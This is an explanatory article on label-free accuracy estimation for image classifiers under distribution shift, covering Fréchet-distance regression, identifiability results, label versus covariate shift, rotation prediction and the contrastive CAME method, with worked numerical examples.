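# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels under distribution shift: contrastive (CAME) and energy-based methods

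## What does estimating accuracy without labels involve?

Automated model evaluation (AutoEval), sometimes called unsupervised accuracy estimation, means estimating a trained model's accuracy on a test set that has no labels. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. AutoEval is needed mostly after deployment, when new pictures keep arriving and nobody has the time or money to label them with the correct classes.

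Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, explain the problem with a digit classifier. Its developers train it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and test it on MNIST images held back from training. It is then used on unlabelled photographs of street numbers, which have colours, shadows and odd typefaces. In the paper's illustration, the classifier scores 98% on the labelled test set, and its accuracy on the unlabelled set is unknown. Deng and Zheng did have labels for one collection of street numbers, called SVHN, and found that their classifier got 25.46% right, where random guessing among ten digits would get about 10%. Without labels, the classifier's owner would not have known that its accuracy was so low. The aim of AutoEval is to produce an estimate near 25% from the photographs and the classifier's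 own behaviour.

### What a classifier puts out

For each image the classifier computes one raw score per class, and these raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{z_l}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is the class with the largest logit, and accuracy is the share of images on which the prediction matches the label.

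A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Softmax doesn't guarantee calibration, and a shift in the data can destroy it, so the 0.936 may not mean a 93.6% chance of being right. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy-based method in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses this overall size.

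### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic from natural shifts, which is the distinction that matters most for AutoEval. A shift is synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy JPEG compression. It is natural if the images are unmodified and come from a different source, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object in unfamiliar scenes.

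Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, since one labelled dataset can be blurred or rotated into any number of copies that keep their labels. Most shifts in deployment, however, are natural. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. They studied robustness rather than accuracy estimation, but their finding raises doubts about whether a method that learns from synthetic shifts will work on natural ones.

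Accuracy can also change when no individual image looks unusual. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its accuracy would therefore be about 53% on a batch with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 44% on an even split.

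Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, had medical diagnosis in mind, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic more patients have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes the condition as

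$$P(X \mid Y=i) = Q(X \mid Y=i) \ \text{for every class } i, \qquad P(Y=i) \neq Q(Y=i) \ \text{in general},$$

where $P$ is the old distribution, $Q$ the new one, $X$ the input and $Y$ its class. These kinds of shift can overlap. Street-number photographs are a natural shift from MNIST, and if house numbers contain more 1s than MNIST does, there is label shift on top.

Peng and colleagues work in the closed-set setting, in which the new data contain the same classes as the training data and no others. So do Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. This setting excludes changes such as letters turning up among the street numbers, where a digit classifier would get every letter wrong. Deng and Zheng concede that their method would still give an accuracy for data with an entirely different set of classes, and that the figure would clearly be incorrect.

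Even when the classes are fixed, most methods rely on a strong assumption about where the change comes from. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a common assumption is that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same.

### The pipeline of Deng and Zheng

Deng and Zheng first tried estimating accuracy as the share of images whose highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the estimate for the street numbers was 10.09%. The same threshold worked well on photographs of everyday objects, where a threshold of 0.9 did much worse. Without labels, we can't know which threshold to pick.

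Their main proposal treats a whole dataset as a single data point and learns accuracy by regression. It goes like this:

1. Take a labelled seed set from the same source as the training data, with no image in common with it. For the digits, this was the MNIST test set.
2. Transform the seed set to make a sample set, and repeat many times with different transformations. The labels carry over, because a 7 on a strange background is still a 7.
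3. Run the classifier on each sample set. Record its true accuracy there, along with a score, meaning a single number computed without the labels.
4. Fit a regression from score to accuracy. Then compute the score on the unlabelled set and read off the estimate.

For the digits, Deng and Zheng pasted each sample set onto a background patch cropped from a random photograph. They then applied three of six transformations (automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation) at random strengths. They made 3,000 sample sets, 2,000 to fit the regression and 1,000 to validate it. For a second classifier, which sorts photographs into 12 classes such as aeroplane, dog and bus, they made 1,600 sample sets.

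The procedure therefore uses many labels, but only ones the developers already have. The regression is also specific to one classifier. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, consider this a serious drawback because every new architecture needs its own regression.

Much of the later work keeps these steps but uses a different score. For example, *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) uses the network's accuracy at predicting how far an image has been rotated.

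### The Fréchet distance as a score

Deng and Zheng's own score measures how far a dataset lies from the training set, as the classifier represents them both. They take the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer as the features of an image, so that each image becomes a list of numbers. Across a dataset these lists have a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Fréchet distance compares the two summaries:

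$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_{ori} - \mu \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{ori} + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_{ori}\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript *ori* marks the original training set, and Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the training features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Two datasets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

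The formula needs $\mu_{ori}$ and $\Sigma_{ori}$, which are computed from the training data. These two quantities stay the same for a given classifier, so its developers could compute them once, keep them and delete the images. Peng and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they object that the method needs access to the training set in every round of evaluation. But their objection holds for someone who downloads a finished model, because that person usually gets neither the images nor the two quantities.

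### Fitting the line by hand

Here are three invented sample sets. The last column shows the value on the straight line that fits them best by least squares.

| Sample set | Fréchet score | True accuracy | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly blurred | 10 | 90% | 89% |
| Rotated | 20 | 74% | 76% |
| New backgrounds | 30 | 64% | 63% |

The mean score is 20 and the mean accuracy is 76. To get the slope, multiply each set's distance from the mean score by its distance from the mean accuracy, add the products, and divide by the sum of the squared score distances: (−10 × 14 + 0 × −2 + 10 × −12) / 200 = −1.3. The line has to pass through the two means, which puts the intercept at 76 + 1.3 × 20 = 102. So

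estimated accuracy = 102 − 1.3 × score.

Now a fourth set arrives without labels, and its score is 25. The estimate is 102 − 32.5 = 69.5%.

The line can give impossible accuracies, such as 102% for a score of 0 and −2% for a score of 80. It can be a decent guide for scores between those of the sample sets, but far outside that range its estimates are guesswork. Using the line also assumes that score and accuracy are related in the fourth set as they were in the three transformed sets, which the fourth set's score cannot confirm.

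### Judging the estimates

Researchers test a method on sets whose labels they have but hide from it. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat{a}_i - a_i \rvert$$

where $a_i$ is the true accuracy on set $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the estimate and $N$ the number of sets. Some papers report root mean squared error (RMSE) instead. It squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so one large miss weighs more.

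Two other measures describe the relation between score and accuracy. R² measures how well a straight line fits. It is 1 minus the sum of the line's squared errors divided by the sum of the accuracies' squared deviations from their mean. In the example above, the line's errors are 1, 2 and 1 points, so R² is 1 − 6/344, or about 0.98. Rank correlation (ρ) depends only on order. It is 1 if score and accuracy put the sets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A good Fréchet score should have a ρ close to −1, since accuracy falls as the distance grows.

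A method can score perfectly on both R² and ρ and still give bad estimates. Suppose the true accuracies on three unlabelled sets are 80%, 60% and 40%, and the method estimates 95%, 80% and 65%. The order is right and the points lie on a straight line, so ρ and R² are both 1. But the estimates are off by 15, 20 and 25 points, an MAE of 20. A different line would have given the right answers, but fitting it would have required the missing labels. A high ρ is enough for deciding which of several sites needs attention first, but not for deciding whether the classifier is safe to leave running.

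Deng and Zheng found something close to this. The ρ between Fréchet distance and accuracy was −0.912 across their synthetic digit sets and −0.908 for the object photographs. They then applied the fitted regressions to real datasets. USPS contains scanned handwritten digits, and the last three sets in the table contain photographs of objects.

| Test set | True accuracy | Linear estimate | Neural network estimate |
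|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46% | 26.28% | 27.52% |
| USPS | 64.08% | 50.14% | 64.11% |
| Pascal | 86.13% | 83.87% | 87.76% |
| Caltech | 93.40% | 79.77% | 89.39% |
| ImageNet | 88.83% | 83.19% | 91.82% |

The line's estimate is within a point of the true accuracy on the street numbers and about 14 points too low on USPS, for an MAE of 7.4 over the two digit sets. The line can also fail because the Fréchet distance measures how far a test set is from the training data, not how hard it is to classify. Caltech's pictures have simple backgrounds and obvious subjects, which makes them easy to classify but unlike the cluttered training photographs. The distance is therefore large, and the line predicts a lower accuracy than the classifier achieves.

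The neural network in the last column replaces the straight line. Its inputs are the distance, the mean features and a condensed version of the covariances. Deng and Zheng suggest that it learned to treat images with simple backgrounds as easy to classify. It needs far more sample sets than the line, which did well with as few as 50.

Five test sets are not many, though, and the advantage looks shakier on the 25 new ones that Sun, Hou and colleagues collected from the web for *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021). On their five sets of digit images, the Fréchet distance alone had an RMSE of 11.91 points, and adding feature means and variances only reduced it to 11.79. They also found accuracy much easier to estimate on synthetic test sets than on real ones. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the Fréchet score's RMSE was 1.94 on synthetic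 sets and 7.66 on pictures from Flickr. They attribute this gap to fitting the regression on synthetic sample sets, which resemble synthetic test sets even when the exact transformations differ. Pham and colleagues later reported an MAE of 11.80 points for Deng and Zheng's method, averaged over five image classifiers. They were promoting a competing method, but their figure is in line with the other results on real images.

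Measured accuracies have an error of their own, because any test set is a finite sample. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn images right, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a language model's test accuracy as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction correct and n is the number of items. The formula holds for any test whose items are marked right or wrong. With 64% correct on 400 labelled images, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 59% to 69%. Miller warns that the formula understates the standard error when items come in related groups, as several digits cropped from one photograph would.

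## Can unlabelled data reveal accuracy at all?

Unlabelled data can reveal a classifier's accuracy only if we also assume something about the classifier or about how the new data differ from the old. This is because accuracy depends on the labels, and the same inputs can come with different labels.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

A classifier trained on MNIST is applied to 1,000 new, unlabelled digits. Of these, 400 have a long downstroke with a shorter stroke joined to its top left, and no crossbar. The classifier predicts 7 for all 400. It classifies 500 of the other 600 digits correctly.

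In world A, the writers make their 7s this way. All 400 shapes are 7s, so the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, or 90%. In world B, the writers put a long upstroke on their 1s and a crossbar through their 7s. All 400 shapes are 1s, so the classifier gets them all wrong and its accuracy is 50%.

Everything a label-free method could use is the same in both worlds: the labelled MNIST images, the classifier, the 1,000 pictures and the logits. The Fréchet distance is therefore the same too, as is any line the developers fitted beforehand to predict accuracy from a score. Any label-free method must then give the same answer in both worlds. Accuracy is 90% in world A and 50% in world B, so answering with either figure risks a 40-point error. The safest guess is 70%, which is wrong by 20 points in both. Collecting a million more unlabelled pictures from the same writers wouldn't reduce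 that 20-point error.

In pure concept shift (or concept drift), the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Such a shift cannot be detected without labels, let alone measured. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank stocks, proves that under such a shift no statistic built only from predicted errors beats chance. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a monitoring system for automated risk decisions registered exactly zero change on all its measures when only the labels changed. The inputs to those measures were identical, so this result was certain in advance and serves mainly as a check on the software.

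### The proposition of Garg and colleagues

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the evaluator knows both the old distribution $P(X,Y)$, labels included, and the new distribution of inputs $Q(X)$ exactly, so there is no sampling error. The evaluator lacks only $Q(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input in the new data.

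Their proposition is that, if we assume nothing about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on the new data if and only if $P(X,Y)$, $Q(X)$ and our assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $Q(Y \mid X)$.

One direction is easy. If we know $Q(Y \mid X)$, we can calculate the accuracy of any classifier $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x Q(x)\, Q(Y = f(x) \mid x)$$

For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two versions of the new labels, $Q$ and $Q'$, both fit everything we know. They disagree on some inputs that do occur. Now choose a classifier to exploit the disagreement. Where class 1 is more likely under $Q$ than under $Q'$, let it predict 0. Where class 1 is less likely under $Q$, let it predict 1. On every disputed input this classifier is right less often under $Q$ than under $Q'$, and elsewhere it does equally well under both. The difference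 in accuracy is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\bigl|\,Q(1 \mid x) - Q'(1 \mid x)\,\bigr| > 0.$$

The classifier has two different accuracies, and nothing the evaluator knows can tell them apart.

Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Anyone who knew $Q(Y \mid X)$ could build that best classifier by always predicting the most probable label.

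However, the proof relies on choosing the classifier last, to suit the disagreement between the two worlds. A classifier that is already in use may have only one possible accuracy even when more than one set of labels is possible. If the digit classifier had called all 400 disputed shapes a 4, it would have been wrong about them in both worlds, and its accuracy would have been 50% in each. So an assumption about the classifier can sometimes replace an assumption about the labels.

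### One set of inputs, two explanations

As a corollary, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift without assumptions on the classifier. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with label shift and covariate shift, two kinds that researchers often assume. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same label probabilities, so $Q(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)$.

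Either assumption is enough to calculate the accuracy by reweighting the old labelled data. Let $\mathbb{1}[f(X)=Y]$ be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $\mathbb{E}_P$ be the average over the old data. Then

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(X)=Y]\right] \qquad\qquad \text{label shift:}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(Y)}{P(Y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(X)=Y]\right]$$

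The two formulas can give different answers for the same data. In an invented example, a hospital test gives a high or a low reading, and a classifier calls every patient with a high reading sick. Among 1,000 past patients with known diagnoses, 180 had high readings, 100 were sick, and the classifier was right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 new patients without diagnoses, 500 have high readings.

| | High, sick | High, healthy | Low, sick | Low, healthy | Accuracy |
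|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% |
| New patients, if label shift | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| New patients, if covariate shift | 250 | 250 | 6 | 494 | 74% |

Under label shift, such as an epidemic, sick people still have a high reading 90% of the time and healthy people 10% of the time, so 500 high readings require half the patients to be sick. Under covariate shift, which could happen if local doctors started referring anyone with a high reading, a patient with a high reading still has an even chance of being sick. The classifier then raises many more false alarms, and its accuracy falls to 74%.

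We can't tell from the readings alone which explanation is correct. Any share of high readings from 10% to 90% is consistent with label shift for some number of sick patients, and any share at all is consistent with covariate shift. A method that estimates accuracy correctly for the epidemic will get it wrong for the referrals.

Garg and colleagues give an example with the same structure but a continuous input. Each class follows a bell curve, and the new inputs mix the same two curves in different proportions. They state that the two formulas then disagree for every classifier, which is slightly too strong because their derivation contains a sign error. The formulas agree if the old classes were equally common and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between the curves. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the formulas disagree.

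### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

Other papers extend these positive results. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers the case in which some of the old labels are also missing. The expected loss on the new data is still identifiable if, among other conditions, the relation between input and label stays the same and the old and new inputs overlap enough. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies the label-shift calculation to a population made up of groups. It assumes that the share of positives within each group can change while the classifier's error rates for positives and for negatives stay the same. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists further assumptions behind existing methods, such as that the classifier is calibrated on the new data, or that the classes are about as common there as before.

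The overlap condition is a serious obstacle for images. A colour photograph of a house number could not appear in MNIST, so $P(X)$ is zero for such a photograph and the weight $Q(X)/P(X)$ is undefined. A person can easily see that a photographed 7 is a 7, but naming the digit is labelling, and the old data contain no pictures of this kind from which a formula could recover the label.

One can also limit how far a relation may shift, instead of assuming that it stays exactly the same, and accept a range as the answer. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this for two models that predict a patient's chance of surviving to a given date. A hospital wants to know which model is more accurate for its own patients before it has seen their outcomes. Without a limit on the shift, even this comparison has no answer. If one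 model gives a patient a 60% chance of survival and the other gives 80%, the second is closer when the true chance is above 70% and the first is closer when it is below, but the hospital can't tell which is the case without outcomes.

Choi and colleagues therefore assume that, among patients with the same pair of predictions, the odds of survival rise or fall by at most a factor of $e^{\gamma}$. With γ = 0.2, the new odds are between about 0.82 and 1.22 times the old. If the same limit applied to accuracy, a classifier that was right on 90% of some kind of input (odds of 9 to 1) would now be right on 88% to 92%.

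Their procedure names a better model only if that model is better across the whole range, after the range is widened for sampling error. Otherwise it makes no choice. In simulations with γ = 0.2, it picked the right model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the setting, and the wrong one in at most 0.1%. These simulations favoured the procedure because the statistical models it fitted had the correct form. Users have to set γ by judgement, because they can't estimate it from the unlabelled data.

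### The same limit for prediction sets

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) gives a related result for classifiers that return a prediction set, a list of plausible labels, instead of a single label. For each class, the set must contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. Both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change in any way (unrestricted joint shift).

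They prove that two versions of the new data can be indistinguishable without labels and still need different lists. Any rule that is reliable on both versions, even a randomised one, must therefore return longer lists than necessary on one of them.

The digit example shows where the needless labels come from. Suppose 100 of the other 600 digits are plain 1s. World B then has 500 1s, and a rule with 90% reliability may miss at most 50 of them. So at least 350 of the 400 disputed shapes must have "1" on their list. The available data are the same in both worlds, so the rule adds "1" to just as many lists in world A, where none of these shapes is a 1. This gives an average of at least 0.35 needless labels per picture across all 1,000.

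Han and colleagues' theorem is about prediction sets. It doesn't directly establish how large the errors in accuracy estimates must be, but accuracy estimation faces the same obstacle. A prediction set that includes every label is always reliable but useless, and the equivalent for accuracy would be to report a range from 0% to 100%. Han and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out label-free guarantees when something links the old data to the new, such as covariate shift or label shift.

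### Why methods can still work

These worst-case results show that any given method will fail on some shift, but not how often such shifts occur. For example, it is uncommon for writers to swap their 1s and 7s while the images stay the same. Garg and colleagues also propose a label-free method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), and report small errors on many benchmarks, though they accept that it must fail on some shifts.

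*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from the observation that many models do well on data quite unlike their training data, which theories based on the distance between the two rarely predict. The paper is about learning a classifier rather than estimating its accuracy, but it shows how unlabelled data can add information if at least one of several candidate features separates the classes well in both the training data and the new data, and also places the new points close to the training points.

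The illustration has two candidate features, a point's horizontal position and its vertical position. In the first case, one feature fails to separate the classes in the old labelled data, so those data are enough to rule it out. In the second, both features separate the old classes, but one puts the new points far from any old ones, so unlabelled new points are enough to rule it out. In the third, both features separate the old classes and put the new points near old ones, but they give the new points different labels, so choosing between them requires new labels.

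### The assumption behind the fitted line

Methods that fit a line on sample sets usually assume that the relation between score and accuracy is the same on the new data as on the sample sets, rather than assuming covariate shift or label shift. This assumption concerns only the overall accuracy of one particular classifier, so it can hold without anyone knowing the label of any new picture. The proposition does not rule it out, because the proposition covers arbitrary classifiers. In the digit example, however, the score is the same in both worlds, so the line can give the correct accuracy in at most one of them.

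Both CAME and Meta-Distribution Energy depend on this assumption. In *CAME*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023) fit a line on 400 transformed copies of a labelled set. They use these synthetic sets because it is hard to collect many natural test sets with the same classes but varied distributions. For Meta-Distribution Energy, Peng and colleagues also fit a line on synthetic sets and apply it unchanged to the new data.

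Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their system assumes image transformations can approximate the variations in real data, and they write that their collection of sample sets "(hopefully) contains the test distributions". They ran a limited test of this assumption by editing their three real sets of object photographs with transformations they had not used in fitting, such as cutting out patches and shearing. They made two edited versions of each set, giving nine sets including the originals. The straight line gave reasonable estimates on six. The other three were the original Caltech set, where the line had already failed, and its two edited versions. The new transformations therefore damaged the relation less than a change in the source of the photographs did.

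Garg and colleagues object that the relation between such scores and accuracy can vary a great deal with the kind of shift. To make sample sets with the right relation, developers would need to know a good deal about the coming shift before deployment, and often they don't. In their experiments, a line fitted on familiar kinds of object predicted accuracy poorly on unfamiliar kinds within the same classes.

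## How does CAME turn a contrastive task into an accuracy estimate?

CAME also trains the classifier to match two altered copies of the same image, a task whose correct answers are known without labels. A fitted line converts the classifier's accuracy on this matching task into an estimate of its classification accuracy. An earlier method used a simpler task, in which the network identifies which way up an image is.

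### Rotation prediction

A network can learn to predict whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees without anyone labeling the photographs, because the rotation applied to each one is the correct answer. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) used this task to teach a network useful features without labels. An object classifier built on those features correctly classified 91.16% of a standard set of small photographs, compared with 92.80% for a network trained with labels throughout.

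Deng and colleagues used the same task to estimate accuracy. Their network has one shared body and two output layers, one for the object's class and one for the rotation, and they train it on the sum of the two losses. At test time they rotate each unlabelled image all four ways and count how often the network predicts the correct rotation.

Across hundreds of synthetic test sets, the two accuracies rose and fell together, with a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.977 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.883 on objects cropped from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and r² is the R² of the least-squares line. On real digit sets, the line's estimate was close for the street numbers (24.84% against a true accuracy of 23.06%) but too low for USPS (53.10% against 65.52%), where the error was about as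 large as that of the Fréchet line.

Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two accuracies move together because both output layers use the same features. When a shift makes those features unsuitable, accuracy falls on both tasks. If so, a side task is useful only when it depends on the features that classification needs. The side task must also be answerable, and they concede that a ball's orientation, for example, can't be determined.

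The side task should also not reduce the classifier's accuracy. A network scored 92.84% on CIFAR-10 with rotation prediction and 92.86% without it. Accuracy on jigsaw puzzles made from the images tracked classification accuracy nearly as well as rotation prediction did (r above 0.95), but adding the puzzles lowered classification accuracy by about 2 points. Restoring colours to grey images made the training unstable.

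### Learning to match copies

Contrastive learning has no trouble with balls, since a ball on grass still resembles another copy of the same photograph. CAME uses SimCLR, a version that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) present in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two copies of each, altered by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. This gives $2N$ copies.
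2. Pass each copy through the encoder $f$, a network that turns it into a list of features.
3. Pass the features through the projection head $g$, a much smaller network, to get a second list of numbers, $z$.
4. Compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.
5. Adjust both networks so that copies of the same image become more similar and copies of different images less so.

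The quantity that step 5 reduces is the InfoNCE loss. For copy $i$ and its partner $j$, Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

This is a softmax over candidate copies instead of classes. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes differences in similarity affect the probabilities more. In a batch of $N$ images, each copy has one partner and $2(N-1)$ wrong candidates, called negatives, so with four images each copy has six negatives.

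The calculation uses no class labels, so a pair of copies made from two different dog images counts as a mismatch, just as a pair made from a dog image and a bus image does.

### CAME's procedure

Peng and colleagues combine this task with ordinary classification in three steps.

1. **Joint training.** A shared encoder feeds two heads. The classification head $h$ produces the logits, and the projection head $g$ produces the lists for matching. Both learn at once from the loss
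$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{NCE}.$$
$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which averages minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. With the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 from the earlier example, it is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.1 if the second is. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the matching task counts.
2. **Sample sets.** They make 400 of these much as Deng and Zheng did, applying three of the same six transformations at random and giving the digits new backgrounds. For the COCO objects, 60 of the sets use ready-made corruptions such as noise and blur instead.
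3. **The line.** With contrastive accuracy as the score, they fit a straight line to the sample sets and use it to estimate classification accuracy on the unlabelled set.

Contrastive accuracy is the share of images in a batch whose first copy is most similar to its own second copy:

$$Acc_{con} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, i = \arg\max_{j}\ \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j^{+}) \Big]$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ belongs to the second copy of image $j$. In their text, Peng and colleagues describe a "soft" version where each image contributes a probability, but their formula and pseudocode count right and wrong answers as above.

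They recommend a weight $\lambda$ below 0.01. Their tests on CIFAR-10 support this only loosely. The error was lowest at 0.001 and highest at 0.1, but a weight of 1.0 gave the second-lowest error.

### A batch of four images

Suppose a batch contains photographs of a brown dog, a black dog, a bus and a boat. The rows of this invented table are the first copies, the columns are the second copies, and each entry is the cosine similarity between the two. The highest value in each row is in bold.

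| | Brown dog | Black dog | Bus | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 0.6 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Black dog | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.9** | 0.3 |
| Boat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.7** |

The model correctly matches the black dog, the bus and the boat, but mistakes the brown dog for the black one. Contrastive accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

The loss for the brown dog at a temperature of 0.5 starts from its similarities divided by 0.5, which are 1.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0. Their exponentials are 3.32, 4.06, 1.22 and 1, and they add up to 9.60. The true partner's share is 3.32/9.60 = 0.35, so the loss is −log 0.35 = 1.06. For the bus the share is 0.60 and the loss 0.51. (SimCLR's loss would also count the other three first copies as candidates.)

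Now suppose that sample sets scored in batches of four had given the line

estimated accuracy = 10 + 0.9 × contrastive accuracy.

The estimate is then 10 + 67.5 = 77.5%. A real test set fills many batches, and the score averages over them.

The classifier may have correctly labeled both animals in the one mismatch here as dogs. It could also call the bus a boat even when the model matches the bus's two copies perfectly. Contrastive accuracy doesn't count classification errors, so it's useful only if it rises and falls with classification accuracy from one dataset to the next.

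### Why batch size and augmentation matter

Removing the black dog from the batch makes the brown dog's best match its own copy, so contrastive accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although neither the model nor the remaining pictures have changed. A larger batch makes the task harder because any extra candidate can score higher than the true partner. If each wrong candidate did so independently with probability $q$, the contrastive accuracy for a batch of $N$ would be $(1-q)^{N-1}$. With $q = 0.001$, this is 88% for a batch of 128 and 13% for a batch of 2,048.

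Peng and colleagues trained their digit classifier with batches of 2,048 and the others with batches of 128, which may help explain why the contrastive accuracies differ so much. On USPS digits, the contrastive accuracy was 42.98%, and the fitted line gave an estimate of 88.40%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the contrastive accuracy was 98.74%, but the estimate was only 45.70%. Converting a contrastive accuracy into an estimate therefore requires a line fitted for the same classifier, batch size and alterations. Even with the right line, a test set full of near-identical pictures, such as frames from one video, would have a lower contrastive accuracy whether or not the pictures were harder to classify.

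The alterations matter just as much. If they are too mild, the two copies are almost the same picture and matching is trivial, as Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) point out in *SelfAugment*. Chen and colleagues found that with only one kind of alteration, a model could match copies almost perfectly and still learn poor features. For example, two crops of the same photograph tend to share their colours, so a network can match them by colour alone. For CAME, a task that easy would put the contrastive accuracy of every sample set near 100%, and one that is far too hard would put them all near chance. In either case the accuracies would vary too little to fit a line. When Peng and colleagues varied the cropping and the colour changes on CIFAR-10, the estimates were best at SimCLR's default settings, which allow crops as small as 8% of the picture.

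### The theorem behind the method

Peng and colleagues motivate CAME with a theorem that ties the contrastive loss to a classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NCE}(f^*) - O(M^{-1/2}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{CE}(f^*) + \log(M/K) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{NCE}(f^*) + O(M^{-1/2})$$

Here $M$ is the number of negatives, $K$ is the number of classes, and $f^*$ is the encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss. $\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that uses each class's average features as its weights for that class. The term $\log(M/K)$ corrects for the two tasks having different numbers of candidates, and $O(M^{-1/2})$ is an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. With many negatives, the two losses differ only by a known constant.

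The theorem comes from *Chaos is a Ladder*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied why a network trained only to tell individual images apart learns features that group the images by class. They argue that strong alterations make different images of one class look alike. For example, photos of two cars can look almost the same when each is cropped to a wheel.

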